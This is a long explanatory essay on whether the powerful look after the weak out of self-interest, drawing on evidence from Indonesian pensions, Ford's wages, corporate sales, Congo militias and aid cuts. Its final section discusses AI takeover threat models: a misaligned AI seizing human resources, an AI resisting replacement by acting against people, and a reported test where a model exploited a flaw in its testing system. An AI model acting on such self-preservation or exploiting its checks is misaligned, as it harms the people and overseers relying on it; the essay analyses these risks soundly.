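Parents decide whether a small child goes to school, and in many countries they later rely on that child to look after them. State pensions reduced this dependence of the stronger party on the weaker one. They are therefore a more direct test of the argument's first premise than the divorce laws, which changed what the weaker party could do.

Bau's *Can Policy Change Culture?* studies ethnic groups in Indonesia whose married daughters traditionally live with their parents. A daughter who stays at home shares what she earns, so her parents have a selfish reason to educate her. Without this custom, parents face a commitment problem, because a girl of ten can't make a binding promise to support them in forty years. Bau found that, relative to their brothers, girls from these groups were more likely to be in school than girls from other groups.

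In 1977 Indonesia set up a pension scheme called Astek for workers in firms with more than 100 employees. Workers saved 1% of their pay, their employers added 1.5%, and workers could take the money as a lump sum when they retired at 55 or later. If parents were educating daughters partly as insurance for old age, the pension gave them less reason to do so.

Bau combined three comparisons to isolate the effect: between women who were young children or not yet born in 1977 and women who had already grown up, between provinces with many pension offices and provinces with few, and between groups whose daughters traditionally stay at home and groups whose daughters don't. A new school or a local boom would affect girls from both kinds of group, so it would largely cancel out. Something else could produce a false result only if it had a larger effect on girls from the groups whose daughters stay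 at home, in the same provinces and at the same time.

At the average level of exposure, the youngest women from these groups became about 7 percentage points less likely to live with their parents after marriage. They were about 5 points less likely to finish secondary school and 1.4 points less likely to complete university. Schooling was rising across Indonesia at the time, so these women benefited less from the increase than they otherwise would have. Women who were too old for secondary school when the scheme began showed no such effect.

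In Ghana, where some groups expect married sons to stay with their parents, a 1972 pension law had a similar effect on boys. Those from these groups became 3 to 3.5 percentage points less likely to finish primary school and about 1.5 points less likely to live with their parents as adults. An unrelated change is unlikely to have affected daughters in Indonesia and sons in Ghana just as each country introduced pensions.

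The size of the Indonesian effect is less certain than its direction. Bau estimates that about 23% of children lived with someone covered by the scheme. If the scheme affected only those children, an overall fall of 5 points would mean a fall of about 22 points among them, which seems a lot for a scheme worth 2.5% of pay. Bau's theory allows for a wider effect, because a custom is easier to abandon when the neighbours are abandoning it too. The comparison with brothers is also imperfect, because their secondary schooling fell by about 3.5 points, although that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When Bau measured exposure by distance to a pension office, the clear loss was in primary rather than secondary schooling.

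Still, this is some of the best evidence that self-interest affects care for the weak. It also suggests that such care can shrink when parents have less need of their children's support. The pension made parents more secure, and some of their daughters apparently got less education as a result. In India, a pension might instead increase schooling. Bau mentions research there suggesting that educated children are much more likely to move away, so parents who need support may give a child less schooling to keep the child at home.

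### What people say about their reasons

The surveys and the changes in the law both indicate that having less to lose gives someone more say. The findings seem to conflict on what happens to the partner who needs the relationship more. Joel's participants were reluctant to leave such a partner, while the American research suggests that some husbands were violent towards wives who could not easily leave. Both can be true, because people can stay with a partner they treat badly, and a violent husband may be especially unwilling to divorce. Joel's result is also about people in general, while a fall in violence or suicide reflects changes in some of the worst marriages.

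The findings on the German couples and the Indonesian parents are in similar tension. Couples were less happy when they expected repayment, yet parents apparently educated a daughter less when they no longer needed repayment from her. The parents may have followed a custom that made schooling worthwhile, and taken it less seriously once they had other savings, without calculating what they would get back. A survey asking whether they expected something back from their children might have missed this.

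People sometimes give unflattering reasons for staying with a partner. In an earlier study of why people stay or leave, described by the University of Utah, people who were dating mostly mentioned things they liked about their partner. Married people more often mentioned what they had invested, their family responsibilities, practical obstacles and fear of uncertainty. About half the participants had reasons both to stay and to leave. Someone can honestly report that she stays because she loves her husband, dreads moving house and worries about the children, without knowing which of these keeps her there.

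What people say about their motives is therefore useful evidence of how they see a relationship, which matters to their partners, as Stocker's example of the hospital patient illustrates. It is weak evidence of what they would do if one of their reasons disappeared. The pension reforms removed part of one reason for educating daughters, and census data show what happened afterward, but not what any particular mother was thinking. A pension would have made a difference to girls whose parents were undecided, but many parents would probably have educated a daughter whether or not they needed her later.

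## The record of employers, rulers and aid donors

Companies, governments and aid agencies often record their reasons, which parents rarely do when they keep a daughter at school, and they act on a far larger scale. But they usually change their behaviour in response to some other change, which may also explain the results. The famous cases are also unrepresentative, since a firm that doubled wages and went bankrupt would probably be forgotten. History is more useful for seeing which of the argument's five premises held in a particular case, and how the stronger party behaved when one stopped holding.

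### Ford's five-dollar day

In 1913 the Ford Motor Company employed an average of about 13,600 men, and 50,448 left during the year. Most of those who left never formally resigned, but were crossed off by the company after missing five days in a row. On a typical day a tenth of the workforce stayed away, so foremen had to put more than 1,300 men on jobs they had not done before.

Ford could easily find new workers. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, describe a very profitable company with a queue of applicants outside, where a man could master most jobs in five or ten minutes. But the company needed enough men to be in their places and working steadily. This mattered more as it introduced the moving assembly line, because each job came to depend on the ones before it.

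John R. Lee, the company's first personnel manager, admitted that it had paid more attention to machines than to men. He told a story about a drop hammer operator whose output suddenly fell. The man's wife was very ill and he was worrying about the medical bills. The company paid off his debts, and his output recovered.

In the summer of 1913 Lee investigated why the men were discontented. He blamed long hours, low pay, bad housing and unpleasant workshops, but thought the worst problem might be how foremen treated the men. In October Ford raised wages by 15% and stopped foremen from firing men at will. Turnover fell that month but then seems to have risen again. On 5 January 1914 Ford cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised the minimum pay for men who qualified from about $2.34 a day to $5. It expected the changes to cost $10 million in the first year, about half its projected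 profit.

| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average workforce | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| Workers who left | 50,448 | 6,508 | 2,931 |
| Annual turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Of those who left, dismissed | 8,490 | 926 | 27 |
| Company's net income | $27.1 million | $31.8 million | $40.3 million |

Absence at Ford fell from 10% to 2.5% between October 1913 and October 1914. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40% to 70%. Henry Ford later denied that the raise had anything to do with charity and called it "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made".

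Lower turnover explains little of the benefit. Raff and Summers put the cost of training a new worker at $30, about a week's pay. They estimate that, after adjusting for a recession, a worker's chance of leaving on any given day fell by 0.52 percentage points. That saved about 16 cents per worker per day (0.0052 × $30), or about 6% of the raise, which cost up to $2.66.

Most of the rest probably came from harder work. A production foreman named Klann recalled that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". Men who could earn only half as much elsewhere put up with it.

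Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, concluded that the usual theories of why high wages raise output did not fit Ford. He argued that the company shared its profits with its workers because it feared they would otherwise act together. Ford could replace any one man within minutes, but it could not run an assembly line if a whole department stopped. The first premise therefore held for the workers as a group but for almost no individual worker.

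### Who qualified for the five dollars

The extra money came with conditions. The Henry Ford's *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (2014), an article by a curator at the museum, explains that a man on $2.30 a day kept that wage and received the other $2.70 as a bonus, which the company called a share of profits. To get it, he had to give up alcohol, keep a clean home, take in no lodgers and save regularly. A new Sociological Department sent inspectors to workers' houses to check. The workers came to resent this, although Lee reported that 69% qualified within six months and 87% within a year.

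Women did not qualify at first. Company officials said this was because women were not usually heads of families. Raff and Summers quote a more cynical explanation from the writer Robert Conot, that women did not work on the assembly line, rarely missed work through drink and did not move from job to job, so the company had no reason to pay them more. If Conot was right, Ford was applying the argument from self-interest exactly, because it raised pay to get better behaviour and gave no raise to women who already behaved well.

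Ford's experience is good evidence that a company can double its wages and prosper, but weaker evidence that the raise caused the prosperity. The number of people on poor relief in Ford's county rose from 5,266 in the year to June 1913 to 19,085 two years later, and people hold on to their jobs when work is scarce. Raff estimated that the recession could account for up to half of the fall in turnover. The company was also changing how it made cars. According to the museum, assembly-line experiments in 1913 and 1914 cut the time needed to build a Model T from 12½ hours to 93 minutes. Output per worker would have risen a good deal even at the old wage, and nobody can compare Ford with an identical company that did not raise wages.

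### When the advantage wore off

The socialist news site WSWS (2014) reports that inflation during the First World War halved what $5 could buy, and that Ford raised the daily rate to $6 in 1919. By that reckoning, $6 was worth about $3 in 1914 money, which was still more than the old $2.34 but a much less remarkable offer. Other carmakers had also begun to pay more. Ford had largely dissolved its Sociological Department by 1921. By 1927, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the company was using former boxers under Harry Bennett to put down protests.

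Neither WSWS nor the blog is sympathetic to Ford, but the change they describe fits the third premise, that generosity must be cheaper than coercion. As Ford's wages became less exceptional, the threat of losing a Ford job became a weaker means of control, and intimidation was an alternative.

Ford's British plant in Manchester went through something similar on a smaller scale. Its manager, Percival Perry, had raised wages from £1.50 to £3 a week, the least he thought a family could live on, and found that the men worked much better. He explained this to Henry Ford in 1912 and may have given him the idea. In 1928 Perry wrote to Ford's son Edsel to ask whether he could cut wages. Raff quotes the start of the key passage: "High wages are a sound investment on our part, but …"

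### Enlightened self-interest as a legal duty

British law requires company directors to reason much as Perry did in 1912. Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, who are normally its shareholders. In doing so, they must "have regard" to matters including the long-term consequences of their decisions and the interests of employees. The official notes to the Act call this principle "enlightened shareholder value".

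Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2022) argue in *Does Enlightened Shareholder Value Add Value?* that the principle makes no difference to directors' decisions. A director who wants to maximise long-term shareholder value already has a reason to treat workers well whenever this benefits shareholders. When it doesn't, a director who follows the enlightened principle must also put shareholders first. The principle could therefore change a decision only if directors had overlooked a way that looking after workers would benefit shareholders. Bebchuk and colleagues see no evidence that directors who are generally well informed about profitable strategies tend to overlook this one.

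They may be a little too confident about that, since the British review of health at work found that managers were losing touch with sick employees, which harmed their own companies. The review came nearly twenty years after Parliament passed the Act, so telling directors to consider their employees does not seem to have solved the problem.

The duty addresses the fifth premise, that the stronger party can foresee the consequences of neglect. It can't help workers if the company already foresees the consequences and would gain by neglecting the workers. Bebchuk and colleagues think such conflicts are common. The economist Mayer (2020), replying to an earlier critique by two of them, argued that directors face difficult trade-offs even when they serve only shareholders. This fairly answers the objection that directors could not cope with more than one goal, but it gives no reason to expect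 them to choose the workers.

Some campaigners want employees' interests to count for their own sake. A bill introduced in October 2024 would require directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, its employees and the environment, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Hinks (2025) reported in *Minister pours cold water on bid to reform directors’ duties* that the government was unenthusiastic when MPs debated the idea.

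### What workers get when a company is sold

The fourth premise, that the stronger party will still be there when the damage arrives, often fails when a company is sold, because the directors who negotiate the terms are about to leave. More than thirty American states passed laws that let directors consider employees, suppliers and local communities when deciding whether to sell. Legislators hoped directors would use this freedom to protect people a new owner might harm.

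Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined 110 sales under these laws, all to private equity firms, which buy companies to raise their financial returns and often cut jobs. Their later study, *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID*, covers every American public company sold for more than $1 billion in the first two years of the pandemic. By then many chief executives had publicly promised to serve workers and communities as well as shareholders.

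| | 110 sales to private equity, 2000–2019 | 122 sales above $1 billion, 2020–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain for shareholders over the earlier share price | 30% | 37% |
| Sales with binding or other formal limits on layoffs | 3% | None |
| Sales in which employees could enforce promises made to them | 6% | None |

In the earlier group, the executives of each company together received an average of $24.5 million in payments connected with their jobs, on top of their profits on shares. In the later group, no seller obtained a payment for workers who would be laid off, although the risk of layoffs was often clear from public statements. Many buyers promised to maintain pay or benefits for a year, but only for workers they chose to keep.

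Protecting the workers need not have stopped a sale. Suppose a buyer offers shareholders a gain of $100 million and plans to lay off 300 people. Paying each laid-off worker $50,000 would cost $15 million and leave the shareholders with $85 million. Bebchuk and colleagues point out that directors who care about workers could often do more for them by selling and giving them part of the proceeds. This answers the objection that such directors refuse to sell and so never appear in the figures.

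Another objection is that the final deal reveals little about how directors behave in ordinary years. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that departing directors have less to fear from shareholders and are therefore freer to be generous. That makes the findings persuasive evidence against relying on directors' kindness. They are weaker evidence about directors' self-interest, because a director who ignores workers on the way out may have treated them well while the company still needed them. The studies also cover what sellers put in contracts, not what happened to the workers afterwards, and a buyer that needs skilled staff has its own reasons to keep them.

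But these studies do weaken a subtler argument from self-interest. If employees expect a fair deal when their company is sold, they may work harder and learn skills that are useful only there, which benefits shareholders. Shareholders would then gain from having directors who meet that expectation. By the time of the sale, however, the employees have already done the work, and directors apparently don't reward them for it. Workers who understand this commitment problem have less reason to make the effort.

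### Taxes and raids in eastern Congo

An armed group that may lose its territory is in a similar position to a departing director, but can do far more harm. In *On the Origins of the State*, the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) tested Olson's theory of stationary bandits in eastern Congo. He and his team collected the histories of several hundred mining sites and villages and compared how armed groups responded when the prices of two minerals rose.

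The price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, rose several-fold in 2000. Coltan is bulky, so an armed group that controls the way out of a mine can see how much is leaving and tax it. After the price rose, armed groups settled at coltan mines, set up illegal customs posts and protected the workers. Gold was much harder to tax at the mine because miners could hide it in their clothes. When gold became more valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where miners spent their money and collected taxes there.

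A high mineral price also makes a single raid more profitable, so it does not always lead armed groups to show restraint. It did where a group could collect an income by staying. Sánchez de la Sierra found that people were generally better off when a local militia or army unit settled among them and taxed them. This evidence is closer to an experiment than Ford's case, because world markets set the prices and neither the miners nor the militias could have caused the rise. Its main weakness is that much of it comes from villagers' memories of events years earlier.

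The protection was fragile. In 2009 the Congolese army drove a Rwandan rebel group, the FDLR, away from villages it had been taxing. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Soeren Henn and colleagues, reports that the rebels responded by robbing people in violent raids, as Olson's theory would predict.

An American law had a comparable effect the following year. It required companies to disclose whether certain minerals came from Congo or its neighbours, and many buyers avoided the region. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017) that armed groups then looted civilians more. The law was meant to deprive these groups of money, but it also removed their reason to protect the mines. The groups had at least needed miners to dig, whereas a government funded by oil can collect its revenue with far fewer people.

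### Giving way to the threat of revolt

Rulers may also need the weak not to revolt. In 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England rioted for higher wages, smashing threshing machines and burning haystacks. The authorities hanged 19 of them and transported several hundred to Australia. At the time, few people could vote and some tiny villages had two members of parliament. The prime minister, Earl Grey, argued openly that reforming Parliament was the way to prevent a revolution.

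Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, looked for signs that voters agreed with him. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and compared the counts with how the constituencies voted in the 1831 election. Supporters of reform did better where more riots had occurred nearby. The election gave Grey the majority he needed, and the Great Reform Act became law in 1832.

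The study compares hundreds of places within one country, so it does not have to explain why Britain reformed when another country did not. Its evidence about motives is less direct. A shopkeeper who saw a haystack burning might have voted for reform because he was frightened, or because he noticed for the first time how poor the labourers were and felt sorry for them.

Fear better explains who benefited. The Act increased the electorate in England and Wales from roughly 370,000 to 650,000, but a man still needed property to vote, so nearly all the new voters were middle class and the labourers who had rioted got nothing. In 1834 the new Parliament passed a poor law that aimed to make relief available only in workhouses, under conditions designed to put people off asking for it. The ruling class had conceded enough to win over people who might have led a revolution, so it had less to fear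 from the poor and could treat them more harshly.

### Scarce labour after the Black Death

Between 1347 and 1351 the plague killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. Landlords suddenly needed the surviving peasants much more, so if the argument from self-interest is right, they should have offered better terms.

English landlords first tried force. A 1351 law required labourers to accept their pre-plague wages and punished those who asked for more. But each landlord could gain by quietly paying a little extra to attract workers, and peasants could move to another estate or a town. Real wages rose considerably over the next century, and by about 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England.

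In much of eastern Europe the opposite happened. From the fifteenth century on, landlords in Poland, Prussia and Bohemia demanded more unpaid work from peasants and stopped them from leaving. Russia bound its peasants to the land permanently in 1649. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour was a cause of serfdom there. Where land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so a landlord who wants to live off their work has to prevent them from leaving.

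The first premise was therefore true across the continent, and landlords could see how much they needed workers. East and west differed on the third premise, that coercion would cost more than better treatment. In the coercion model, this is because workers in the west had better alternatives. The historian Robert Brenner put more weight on politics, arguing in 1976 that western peasants had a longer history of acting together against their lords and that eastern villages were less able to resist.

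These explanations are hard to separate, because western Europe had both more towns and better organised peasants. Eastern landlords were profiting from growing grain exports, which gave them another reason to demand more work. Serfdom in the east spread mostly a century or more after the plague, and preserved pollen suggests that farming in parts of Poland never collapsed as it did in the west, so the plague may have killed far fewer people there. Historians have only one such event to study, and many neighbouring regions influenced one another. They know from Russia that scarce labour does not always lead to good treatment, but they cannot say with much confidence how often it does.

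### Vaccines for other countries

Aid donors depend less on the people they help than landlords do on peasants, but economists have sometimes argued that donors depend on them more than it seems. In January 2021, when rich countries had reserved most of the first COVID-19 vaccines, Cem Çakmaklı and colleagues published *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations*, which combined a model of the epidemic with data on trade among 65 countries. If workers in an unvaccinated country fall ill, its factories export fewer parts and its people buy fewer foreign goods. A fully vaccinated country can therefore lose money when its suppliers and customers are not vaccinated.

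"The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations" estimated that rich countries could bear up to 49% of the economic cost of leaving poorer countries unvaccinated in 2021, or about $4.5 trillion in the worst case. The international programme to supply tests, treatments and vaccines was about $27 billion short of the funding it needed at the time.

If the worst case had been certain and the $27 billion could have prevented it, a country expecting to bear only 1% of the rich world's losses would have saved $45 billion. It could have paid the full $27 billion alone and still been $18 billion better off. Waiting for others to pay in order to save money would have been very risky.

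Rich countries gave money and Covid-19 vaccines, but much too slowly. COVAX, the main scheme for sharing the vaccines, was meant to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had received even one dose.

Governments had reasons to discount the forecast, though they may simply have failed to act on a good one. The International Chamber of Commerce, which was campaigning for wider vaccination, had commissioned the study, and the $4.5 trillion was the study's most pessimistic figure. The main drawback of sharing doses was that there were too few for everyone in early 2021, so each one sent abroad meant that somebody at home had to wait. A politician facing an election would give more weight to that person's anger than to a loss of trade spread over many companies.

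The worst economic harm from unequal vaccine sharing does not seem to have happened. The world economy grew by about 6% in 2021, although it might have grown faster with more even sharing. Any argument from long-run self-interest is hard to test, because when the strong neglect the weak and do well anyway, nobody can observe how much better they would have done by helping.

### America's aid cuts

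In January 2025 the United States paused nearly all its foreign aid. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said every programme would have to make America safer, stronger or more prosperous. Six weeks later he announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency. The agency stopped running aid programmes on 1 July.

Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* (2025) that cuts on this scale could cause more than two million additional deaths a year, or about 14 million by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They compared death rates in countries that had received different amounts of USAID money over two decades. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development had estimated from the effects of individual health programmes that American aid was saving about 3.3 million lives a year.

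These figures are model estimates, not counts of deaths. Cavalcanti and colleagues assumed that the cuts would last and could not fully separate the effects of USAID from everything else that made some countries healthier. The toll would be lower if other donors or the countries themselves replaced the money. But the two estimates use quite different methods, and both imply that deep, lasting cuts would kill very many people.

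Rubio stated his test in terms of American interests, and an enlightened version of it would protect some programmes. An Ebola outbreak can reach the United States by plane, so Americans gain from stopping it early. The State Department's global health strategy, published in September 2025, accordingly gave a high priority to containing outbreaks. But a child's death from malaria in Mozambique poses almost no threat to anyone in Ohio and has a tiny effect on American trade, so an official could apply the test carefully and honestly and still stop funding mosquito nets.

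Officials were probably not so careful. They had only six weeks to judge the long-run effects of thousands of programmes, and many people in the government already disliked foreign aid. The cuts are therefore poor evidence of how much aid a truly enlightened self-interest would support. They do show how little protection the weak have when a government that wants to save money also decides what its interests are.

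### When self-interest runs out

Glanville, in *Self-Interest and the Distant Vulnerable*, argues that this problem is old. The seventeenth-century German philosopher Samuel Pufendorf thought states should help one another because they would need help themselves. But he also thought a state could expel foreigners during a famine to save food for its own citizens. His critic Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied that if material advantage is the only reason to behave well, nothing restrains a person who can profit from a great crime and get away with it.

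Glanville finds the same limit in modern interventions. In 1999 NATO members had selfish reasons to stop the ethnic cleansing of Kosovo, because refugees would flee into the rest of Europe and the alliance's reputation was at stake. European states had no comparable interest in Rwanda during the genocide of 1994. Syria's civil war began to matter more to Europeans when Syrian refugees arrived, while the crisis in the Central African Republic remained far away. The victims' need was extreme in all four cases, but how much their suffering affected Europeans depended on their distance from Europe.

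Two pairs of wars are too few to establish a rule, and practical differences may also explain where governments intervened. NATO could bomb Serbia from nearby bases, for example, and intervening in Rwanda would have been difficult in other ways. But whatever each government's motives were, self-interest gives a powerful country no reason to prevent deaths that don't affect its interests.

The usual reply is that politicians appeal to the national interest because they think voters will not pay for kindness to strangers. When President Obama defended the intervention in Libya in 2011, he warned that a massacre would send refugees into Tunisia and Egypt and encourage other dictators. Glanville accepts, with regret, that arguments from interest still seem crucial for winning support. Following Leibniz, he suggests broadening what counts as an interest to include the pleasure and pride people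 feel when they help.

Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, appealed to something like national pride in 2015, when she said she was happy that people abroad associated her country with hope. Germany took in around a million asylum seekers. Public enthusiasm then faded and Merkel introduced restrictions, so pride was not a very stable motive. An appeal to pride also doesn't help victims whom the public doesn't feel proud to rescue.

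Moral appeals may work better than politicians assume. Politicians choose arguments they believe will persuade voters, but they may be wrong about what does. President George W. Bush described his plan to treat AIDS in Africa as "a work of mercy" when he proposed it in 2003, and Congress supported it with large majorities from both parties. Some supporters also argued that AIDS threatened the stability of African states, so they did not rely on the moral argument alone. The programme, known as PEPFAR, suffered badly from the cuts of 2025. But when the White House asked Congress that summer to cancel $9.4 billion it had already approved, mostly for foreign aid, Republican senators insisted on removing a $400 million cut to PEPFAR before they would pass the rest.

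## Would powerful AI, or its owners, still need people?

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, might not need people at all, whereas even the armed groups in eastern Congo needed miners to dig. The argument's first premise, that the stronger party depends on the weaker, would then be false for the whole human race. In a less extreme case, the premise could also become false if AI systems that obey their owners leave those owners with little use for workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

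Thompson, the economist who derived the restraint condition for a superintelligence, considers misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. He asks when the AI would gain by leaving people something, and considers cases in which people are in a progressively weaker position.

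### Punishment, flight, taxes and credit

Suppose people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting its electricity. They will do so only if they would lose less by punishing a theft than by putting up with it. If they would lose 40 from a theft and 30 from punishing it, the AI can expect punishment and will buy its zinc instead of stealing it. If they would lose 60 from punishing it, they won't punish the theft, and the AI will steal the zinc.

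An AI may be too strong for people to punish but have equally strong rivals they can move to. A patient AI then takes less than everything people have so that they stay, as a lord does when his villagers can leave. It still steals from them, but they can choose the AI that takes the least.

If one AI has no rivals, or the rivals collude, people can't turn to a competing AI. Thompson expects a patient AI to tax them rather than ruin them, because it can collect more when they produce more. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would be less afraid to produce more. He expects AI to be very patient, since software has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. He therefore warns against trying to make AI safer by giving it short-term goals, which would give a powerful AI more reason to take what it can immediately.

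Even an AI with backups may not be patient, because AI companies often replace their models. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI that wants to survive and expects a new version to replace it may rush to act against people, even if its plan might fail. It would be like Olson's autocrat who expects to be gone by the next harvest.

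In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to steal. People respond by producing only enough zinc for themselves, which leaves little to steal, so an AI that wants more must pay in advance. Suppose paying in advance is worth 50 to the AI but the zinc arrives one period later, while ignoring people and doing something else is worth 30 now. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 30/50, or 0.6. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's work on how people traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

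Thompson describes each case as worse for people than the one before, but his payoffs suggest that people do better in the last case than in the one before it. In the last case, the AI has one chance to steal, and a patient AI pays people the full price for their zinc. Thompson lets people decide how much to produce in this case, so they can bargain by threatening to stop working. In the case before, the AI rules people permanently and taxes them forever, and he gives them no choices. But an AI strong enough to take everything people own could presumably also punish them for idleness, as the employers do in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coerced labour. It might also take back its payment once it had the zinc.

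Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor flee. He accepts that the same logic fits slavery. A patient AI that owned people would provide food, medical care and education if these raised what it could extract from them over the years, and would avoid any torture that made them less productive. He calls this a "shield against gratuitous cruelty", but it does not protect people from cruelty that increases output. The Virginia planter who hired Irishmen for dangerous drainage work gave the people he owned the same kind of protection.

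### What people produce and what they use up

In all these cases, the AI has a use for something that people make. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote. He argues that even if an AI could make zinc more efficiently than people, it might do better to leave zinc to them and use its computing power for harder problems, such as interstellar engineering.

This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, explains it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia can make 10 hotdogs in six hours or 15 buns in four. Sylvania needs ten hours for either, so it is worse at both. But in the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so a hotdog costs Sylvania less in lost buns. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30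 buns, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, both save time:

| | Hours of work without trade | Hours of work with trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedonia | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 |

The example shows that both countries can gain from trade, compared with leaving each other alone, but not that the weaker one will gain much. According to an article on Econlib, the theory of comparative advantage does not predict how the two sides will divide the benefit, and the benefit may not be enough to live on. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived but were often no longer worth the cost of feeding.

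Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that once computers could do any job, an employer would pay a worker no more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a bookkeeper's work for a year took $500 of computing power, she could earn at most $500 a year, even if her food and rent cost more.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would not fall if labour and computing power were the only scarce resources. Any group of workers could then set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they do today. He accepts that this argument fails if the workers also need scarce land or energy, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Even then, he argues, people's total income from wages and land would rise, since they own the land. But that total could rise while people who own no land became poorer, and the argument assumes that landowners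 can keep what they own.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that an AI strong enough to take people's land could gain more by using it itself than by leaving them on it. In an example with invented numbers, a person with a plot of land and some electricity makes goods worth 30 a year to an AI and needs 20 of that to live, so the AI can take at most 10 every year. If its own machines could make a profit of 15 a year from the same land and electricity, it would gain by getting rid of the person. In the restraint condition, T is then 10 and s is 15, so the AI would not hold back however patient it was.

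An AI's patience can even be bad for people here. Suppose the AI loses 40 once by clearing the land and gains an extra 5 in every later year. Clearing the land benefits it only if its discount factor is above about 0.89, so a short-sighted AI would leave the person alone. Thompson's three conditions are therefore not necessary for the worst outcome, since a patient AI could also bring it about if the resources people use were worth more to it than the surplus they produce. Yudkowsky suggests that this is why comparative advantage did not protect Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

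Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, perhaps by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they would pay with if they had nothing it wanted.

### How much a superintelligence would spare

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight only if it wanted to, even if doing so took almost nothing from it. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could collect nearly all of it without touching Earth's share. Yudkowsky points out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

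This answers the claim that an indifferent AI would spare people because the universe is large. But sparing people would take so few resources that an AI with even a slight concern for them might do it. It would then be acting from weak altruism and would not need a self-interested reason.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started the program itself and made it output the answer. This shows how far a model may go to finish a task, but not that it would want all the sunlight. His better argument is that a company whose AI settled for a small solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one.

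Bengio and colleagues expect an AI that wants to survive to have another reason to end its dependence on people, because they might switch it off. It might make a deal while it was weak, but they think it would probably keep the deal only until it could win a conflict. This is a commitment problem, like the one facing a country whose rival is growing stronger. (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights partly to make cooperation more attractive to both sides.)

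Bengio and colleagues point out that agreements between countries tend to last when neither can be sure of destroying the other safely. They think AI is more like an invasive species than a predator that may spare some of its prey because it needs them, since companies design AI to do what people already do. This comparison leaves out that people and AI can negotiate, which is how many rivals avoid fighting. But negotiation may not help a party that has nothing to offer and cannot do any damage.

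### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) answers that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks and chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants would work for about $5 worth of food a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs. People do not hire ants because nobody can explain the job to them or promise them food in return, but an AI could explain a job to us.

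Grace's figures are rough guesses, but her point holds even if ants would clean cafeterias badly. She observes that even a creature with no skills could be worth rewarding for getting out of the way. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

But that payment is limited by the cost of killing the ants. A householder with a cheap and reliable poison would have no selfish reason to offer much honey. Grace also accepts that people may eventually become less useful to AI than ants could be to us, since ants can do things we cannot. She thinks this might happen well after AI becomes very powerful, and that people would still have niche uses until then. Her reply refutes the claim that great power always rules out trade, but it does not show that people will always be able to earn enough to live on from their labour.

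### Owners who no longer need workers

An AI that does exactly what its owners want could leave most people in a similar position with those owners. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy and food. People may keep some other jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance. Their wages could be higher than today's while their share of total income fell towards zero, because almost all the growth would come from computers.

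Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a future with powerful AI "we would not be missed". In Emerson's terms, workers would lose their power even if they were well off, because employers would lose almost nothing if their workers walked out.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax. A technology company does its engineers' laundry because they might otherwise join a competitor. If AI did the work, these services would no longer pay for themselves.

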